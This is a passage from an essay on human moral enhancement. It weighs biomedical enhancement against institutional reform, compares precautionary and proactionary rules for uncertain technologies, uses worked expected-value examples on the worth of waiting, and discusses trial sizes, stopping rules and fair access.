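But institutional reform requires laws, and Persson and Savulescu doubt that voters in rich democracies, as they are now, would elect politicians who promised to make them pay to benefit poor foreigners or people not yet born. Decades ago the United Nations set rich countries a target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, and only a few have met it. This is a serious difficulty for the view that institutions are enough. British abolition shows that a legislature will sometimes accept large costs for the sake of distant strangers, but not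 that legislatures will do so reliably.

Even if institutions fall short, enhancement may not make up for their failings. Persson and Savulescu concede that no foreseeable biomedical method would make people's concern for others less partial. They hope future methods could strengthen that concern, so that people would care more about strangers once education had lowered the barriers to doing so. But the stronger concern could also go mostly to friends and relatives.

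It is also unclear how impartial people should become. Brownstein and Kelly cite a study by Ed Diener and colleagues, based on surveys of more than 1.5 million people in 166 countries, which found that strong social relationships are almost necessary for being very happy. Brownstein and Kelly worry that global markets and other large institutions may weaken local communities even as they spread concern for strangers. A drug that made people impartial could weaken those communities more directly.

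### The argument for doing both

Fabiano thinks we don't yet have good reason to strongly prefer either moral enhancement or institutional progress. Critics of moral enhancement put the burden of proof on its supporters because it is risky and untested. He replies that institutional progress also has serious drawbacks and uncertain results, so both sides should share the burden more evenly.

He questions, for example, whether the decline in wars shows that people have become more peaceful. He cites research by Bear Braumoeller suggesting that countries have become more willing to fight, and that wars are rarer only because countries are now further apart on average. Very large wars are also so infrequent that a few decades without one prove little. If such a war had a 1 per cent chance of starting each year, there would still be a 44 per cent chance of having none from 1945 to 2026.

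Fabiano's other comparison is much less convincing. He treats the Iraq War as an attempt to spread democracy and notes that it cost more than a trillion dollars and killed hundreds of thousands of people. He finds it hard to imagine that giving one hostile country a drug that reduces aggression would be more expensive or more deadly. But an invasion is not a typical way to build institutions. A government that refused to hold free elections would hardly let foreigners make its soldiers less aggressive, so giving them the drug might also require an invasion.

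He makes a stronger case that a trait's history matters, even to someone who knows exactly how it works today. Suppose part of the immune system evolved to fight a germ that is now dormant. It might look useless in a complete description of a healthy person's body. Only someone who knew its history would realize that removing it could be fatal if the germ returned. This is a good reply to the idea that evolutionary history is irrelevant once scientists understand the present mechanism, but it also gives anyone who wants to alter moral traits a reason for caution.

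It is reasonable to research enhancement while also improving institutions and psychological knowledge, since a trial of a new drug need not take money from schools or courts. But this does not settle when anyone should use the results of enhancement research.

### Flawed designers

Anyone who believes that people are too flawed to solve their problems has to explain how those same people could run an enhancement programme. Alexander Andersson raised this difficulty as a master's student in Gothenburg, in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable*. He argued that if officials write the rules before anyone is enhanced, the rules will reflect the officials' own moral defects, and that if they enhance people first, nobody fit for the task will be supervising the work.

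Buchanan and Powell make a related charge of inconsistency. A worldwide enhancement programme would need political agreement, enforcement and broad public support. If a society could achieve all that, its culture would be strong enough to deal with climate change or war by ordinary means.

The alternative has the same circularity, because flawed people also write constitutions, run schools and bring up children. One commenter on Andersson's post made this point about moral education, and Andersson agreed, though he considered biomedical enhancement riskier. Persson and Savulescu call this a boot-strapping problem and admit that they see no satisfactory solution. They say it affects every method of improvement that people must apply to themselves.

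Stefan Schlag argued that getting people to accept biomedical moral enhancement would be as hard as getting them to deal with climate change. Persson and Savulescu, in *Biomedical moral enhancement*, give the partial answer that people can be moral enough to plan ahead without being moral enough to resist temptation. In a calm moment, someone may decide to fly less for the sake of the climate while knowing that they will give in when the next cheap holiday comes along. They could choose a treatment now that would strengthen their resolve later.

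People already try to improve their own behaviour without drugs. Douglas (2011), in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, imagines a repeatedly unfaithful man who tells his friends he will never again go to a certain bar, so that he would be embarrassed if they saw him there. This works because he disapproves of his own behaviour, so it would not help with a committed racist who has no wish to change. Demand for moral enhancement could be low even among ordinary people. In a survey of nineteen traits that Douglas mentions, people were least willing to enhance empathy and kindness.

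Persson and Savulescu also hope that small improvements will build on one another, because early successes make later ones more likely. But early failures can also make later failures more likely. Suppose that each step has a 60 per cent chance of improving people's judgement and otherwise makes it worse. If the steps did not affect each other, the chance of three improvements in a row would be 22 per cent, and the chance of three failures 6 per cent. If instead each improvement raises the next step's chance of success by 10 percentage points and each failure lowers it by 10, the chance of three improvements rises to 34 per cent, but the chance of three failures roughly doubles to 12 per cent.

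Small steps therefore help only if someone notices a failure before the next step. British parliamentary reform shows how this can happen in institutions. The Parliament that widened the vote in 1832 was unrepresentative, and many of its members had gained from the old system, but it still produced a somewhat better Parliament, which abolished slavery the next year. Throughout, petitioners, journalists and rebels outside Parliament could see what it was getting wrong, and a later Parliament could repeal any law that failed.

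A moral treatment is harder to correct because, like Steve's pills, it can change how people judge the treatment itself. People who hadn't taken it could still object, but if everybody took it, nobody would be left to judge it with an unaltered mind. A society could partly avoid this problem by keeping each change small, leaving some people untreated, and giving the power to stop the programme to people who had neither designed it nor taken part. These safeguards depend on institutions that already work fairly well, which is the best reason for improving them early.

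### Three rules for uncertain technologies

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for dealing with technologies whose effects are uncertain. The mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration says that when serious or irreversible damage is threatened, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for putting off cost-effective measures to protect the environment. Stronger versions require anyone who proposes a risky activity to show that it is safe.

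A strong version of the precautionary principle would forbid heritable editing for enhancement until its supporters had shown it was safe, which is close to the thinking behind the proposed ten-year moratorium. A mild version would allow research to continue under safeguards. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version gives no guidance, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. If Persson and Savulescu are right that unenhanced humanity may destroy itself, the strong version would also require a government to show that leaving everyone unenhanced was safe, which it could not do.

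The philosopher Max More, who wants people to use technology to overcome human limits, proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 to replace the precautionary principle. It puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They must count the benefits a ban would prevent as well as the harms, and any restriction should be in proportion to the danger. Applied to enhancement, the principle would let informed adults try new drugs and let regulators step in as evidence of harm appeared.

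More's principle suits short-acting drugs and adult volunteers. It is much less suitable for editing embryos, because embryos cannot volunteer and the harm may not appear for decades. By the time regulators had evidence against an embryo edit, thousands of children might carry it. The principle also gives the most weight to individual freedom, although many of the dangers under debate fall on people who never used the technology.

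Bostrom's idea of differential technological development is that societies should develop protective technologies sooner and delay dangerous ones. Fabiano thinks this would mean developing deep moral enhancement before any powerful technology that one group could use to kill a large part of humanity. He also thinks countries could not agree on such an order, because a country that broke the agreement would gain an enormous advantage.

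That objection applies mainly to delaying dangerous technology. A single country can speed up work on a protective technology without anyone else's consent. Suppose a dangerous technology is 10 years away and the defence against it is 15 years away. If one government doubled the pace of work on the defence, it would be ready in seven and a half years, before the dangerous technology, even if nobody slowed the dangerous work.

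It is harder to say which kinds of enhancement are protective. Greater intelligence could speed up work on both weapons and vaccines. Psychological knowledge, which the institutions-first view treats as a safe place to start, has the same problem. Research on how people form beliefs could help schools teach students to recognise propaganda and also help governments write it. Better methods for detecting a treatment's side effects are easier to classify as protective, because they are useful to almost everyone except people who want to hide the harm.

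Of the treatments discussed so far, a short-acting drug for a volunteer with violent impulses would probably be acceptable under all these rules except the strongest version of the precautionary principle. Differential development would mean delaying a large heritable change in intelligence until there were ways to detect and limit the harm, while More would ask what people would lose by waiting.

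### What waiting is worth

Suppose that an enhancement has a 60 per cent chance of bringing a society a benefit worth 100 and a 40 per cent chance of doing irreversible harm worth 150. The expected value of acting now is:

*0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 150 = 0*

If the society could find out which outcome to expect before deciding, it would go ahead in the good case and refuse in the bad one. It would then have a 60 per cent chance of gaining 100 and would otherwise lose nothing, so waiting would be worth 60 minus the loss from the delay. Waiting is better than acting now as long as that loss is less than 60.

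Bostrom and Ord are right that surprises can be good as well as bad, and the example allows for both. But a society that waits can still have the good outcome later, and it cannot undo the bad outcome once it has acted. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the same point about building on wild land. A government that puts off damming a valley can still build the dam next year, but it cannot get the old valley back after flooding it.

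The table shows how far the answer depends on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Acting now is worth | Waiting is worth, before the cost of delay | Waiting is better if delay costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| The chance of success is 80 per cent | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| Research gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| Research gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time | 0 | 12 | 12 |
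| Research teaches nothing | 0 | 0 | Never better |

Imperfect research is worth less because it leads to two kinds of mistake. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, the society goes ahead in only four-fifths of the good cases, gaining 48, but also in one-fifth of the bad cases, losing 12. The last row matters to anyone who wants enhancement to wait for "more understanding", because a ban that also stopped the research would bring all the losses of delay and little knowledge.

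An urgent threat can remove the advantage of waiting. Suppose a successful enhancement would also prevent a catastrophe that would cause a loss of 1,000 and has a 10 per cent chance of happening during the delay. Because the enhancement has a 60 per cent chance of success, the delay adds an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.1 × 1,000, or 60, which cancels the benefit of learning first. If the chance of catastrophe were 5 per cent, the added loss would be 30 and waiting could still be worthwhile.

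The risk of delaying enhancement depends on when a threat arrives as well as how large it is. Selected embryos take about twenty years to grow up, so a ten-year delay would not weaken protection against a catastrophe in the next decade. The delay would matter only for threats in the ten years after the first children would otherwise have grown up.

A reversible trial can be better than either acting at once or waiting. Suppose a trial with a few volunteers reveals the outcome almost immediately, and a failure loses 10 instead of 150. Starting the trial is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10, or 56, so it is better than waiting if the delay would lose more than 4. But if the trial detects the harm only half the time, and the society goes ahead whenever it detects none, the expected value falls to 28. Short trials are much better for finding side effects in individuals than for predicting what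 a change would do to courts, politics or relations between countries.

These numbers are all invented, and nobody could estimate the real ones with much confidence, but the example shows what each side has to argue. Those who favor waiting must say what people would learn in the meantime, while those who favor acting now must show that people would lose a great deal by waiting or that any harm from enhancement could be reversed.

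### What would count as enough understanding

Nobody will ever fully understand human psychology, so requiring full understanding before allowing enhancement would amount to a permanent ban. It is more practical to ask what people need to know before taking a particular step. Gordon and Ragonese would open enhancement to the public once a safe and effective moral enhancement existed, but somebody would still have to decide how much evidence was enough to call it safe.

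Medical trials, which start with a few volunteers and grow in stages, are a workable model for testing enhancements, but a trial's size limits what it can show. If none of 300 people suffers a particular serious harm, researchers can be about 95 per cent confident that its rate is below 1 in 100. To be as confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they would need 30,000 people with no cases. A treatment that harmed one person in 1,000 could easily look safe in a small trial and then hurt 50,000 people in a country that gave it to 50 million.

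Researchers also need to decide in advance which results would make them stop a trial, because people who have spent years on a treatment will be tempted to explain away bad results. Suppose that 1 per cent of children have a disorder, and that a trial of 100 edited children will halt if four or more have it. If editing makes no difference, the trial has about a 2 per cent chance of halting by mistake. If editing raises the rate to 5 per cent, the chance of halting is about 74 per cent, so the researchers would miss a fivefold increase about a quarter of the time. A lower threshold would catch more real harm but cause more false alarms.

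Britain has introduced one heritable technique in roughly this way, though to prevent disease rather than to enhance people. In mitochondrial donation, doctors use a donor's egg to replace faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply energy and carry a small amount of DNA. Parliament made it legal in 2015, and the fertility regulator must approve each patient's case. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births, and they are offering the children check-ups until age five.

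Five years of check-ups would be far too short to assess a change in intelligence, and inherited effects would take another generation to appear. If each step raised ability by 10 points and began only when the children from the previous one were 20, people with the full 30 points would reach adulthood after about sixty years. A stopping rule could prevent more such births but not reverse the change in children who already carried it.

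In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), Buchanan recommends starting with genetic changes that keep traits within the range found in existing people, affect only the person who receives them, and are reversible. These rules would exclude radical enhancement in Agar's sense, at least at first. They would also exclude most changes to embryos, which are permanent.

Staged trials would not show what happens when an enhancement becomes common, so a government could limit the share of children born with it each year and raise the limit only if institutions were coping. It would have to decide beforehand how to judge this, for example by the gap in exam results between enhanced and unenhanced children or by public trust in the courts, though other events would affect these measures too.

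Limiting numbers creates a fairness problem, because rich families would probably take the available places or go abroad. Buchanan's proposals for access apply once a technology has proved valuable. With Tony Cole and Robert Keohane, he suggested an international institute to help important innovations reach poor people faster. It could offer prizes and grants, lengthen patents for companies that made their products widely available, and, when a product was spreading too slowly, license other manufacturers to make it, with compensation for the patent holder. Buchanan also argues that governments have reason to subsidise enhancements that make people more productive, as they do schooling.

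Licensing works best for something that other companies can copy cheaply, such as a pill. It would do less for embryo selection. Orchid charges $25,000 to score ten embryos, and IVF costs about $15,000 more. If a licence cut the cost of scoring by 90 per cent, parents would still pay about $17,500, most of it for doctors, drugs and laboratory work. Wide access would therefore need public money as well.
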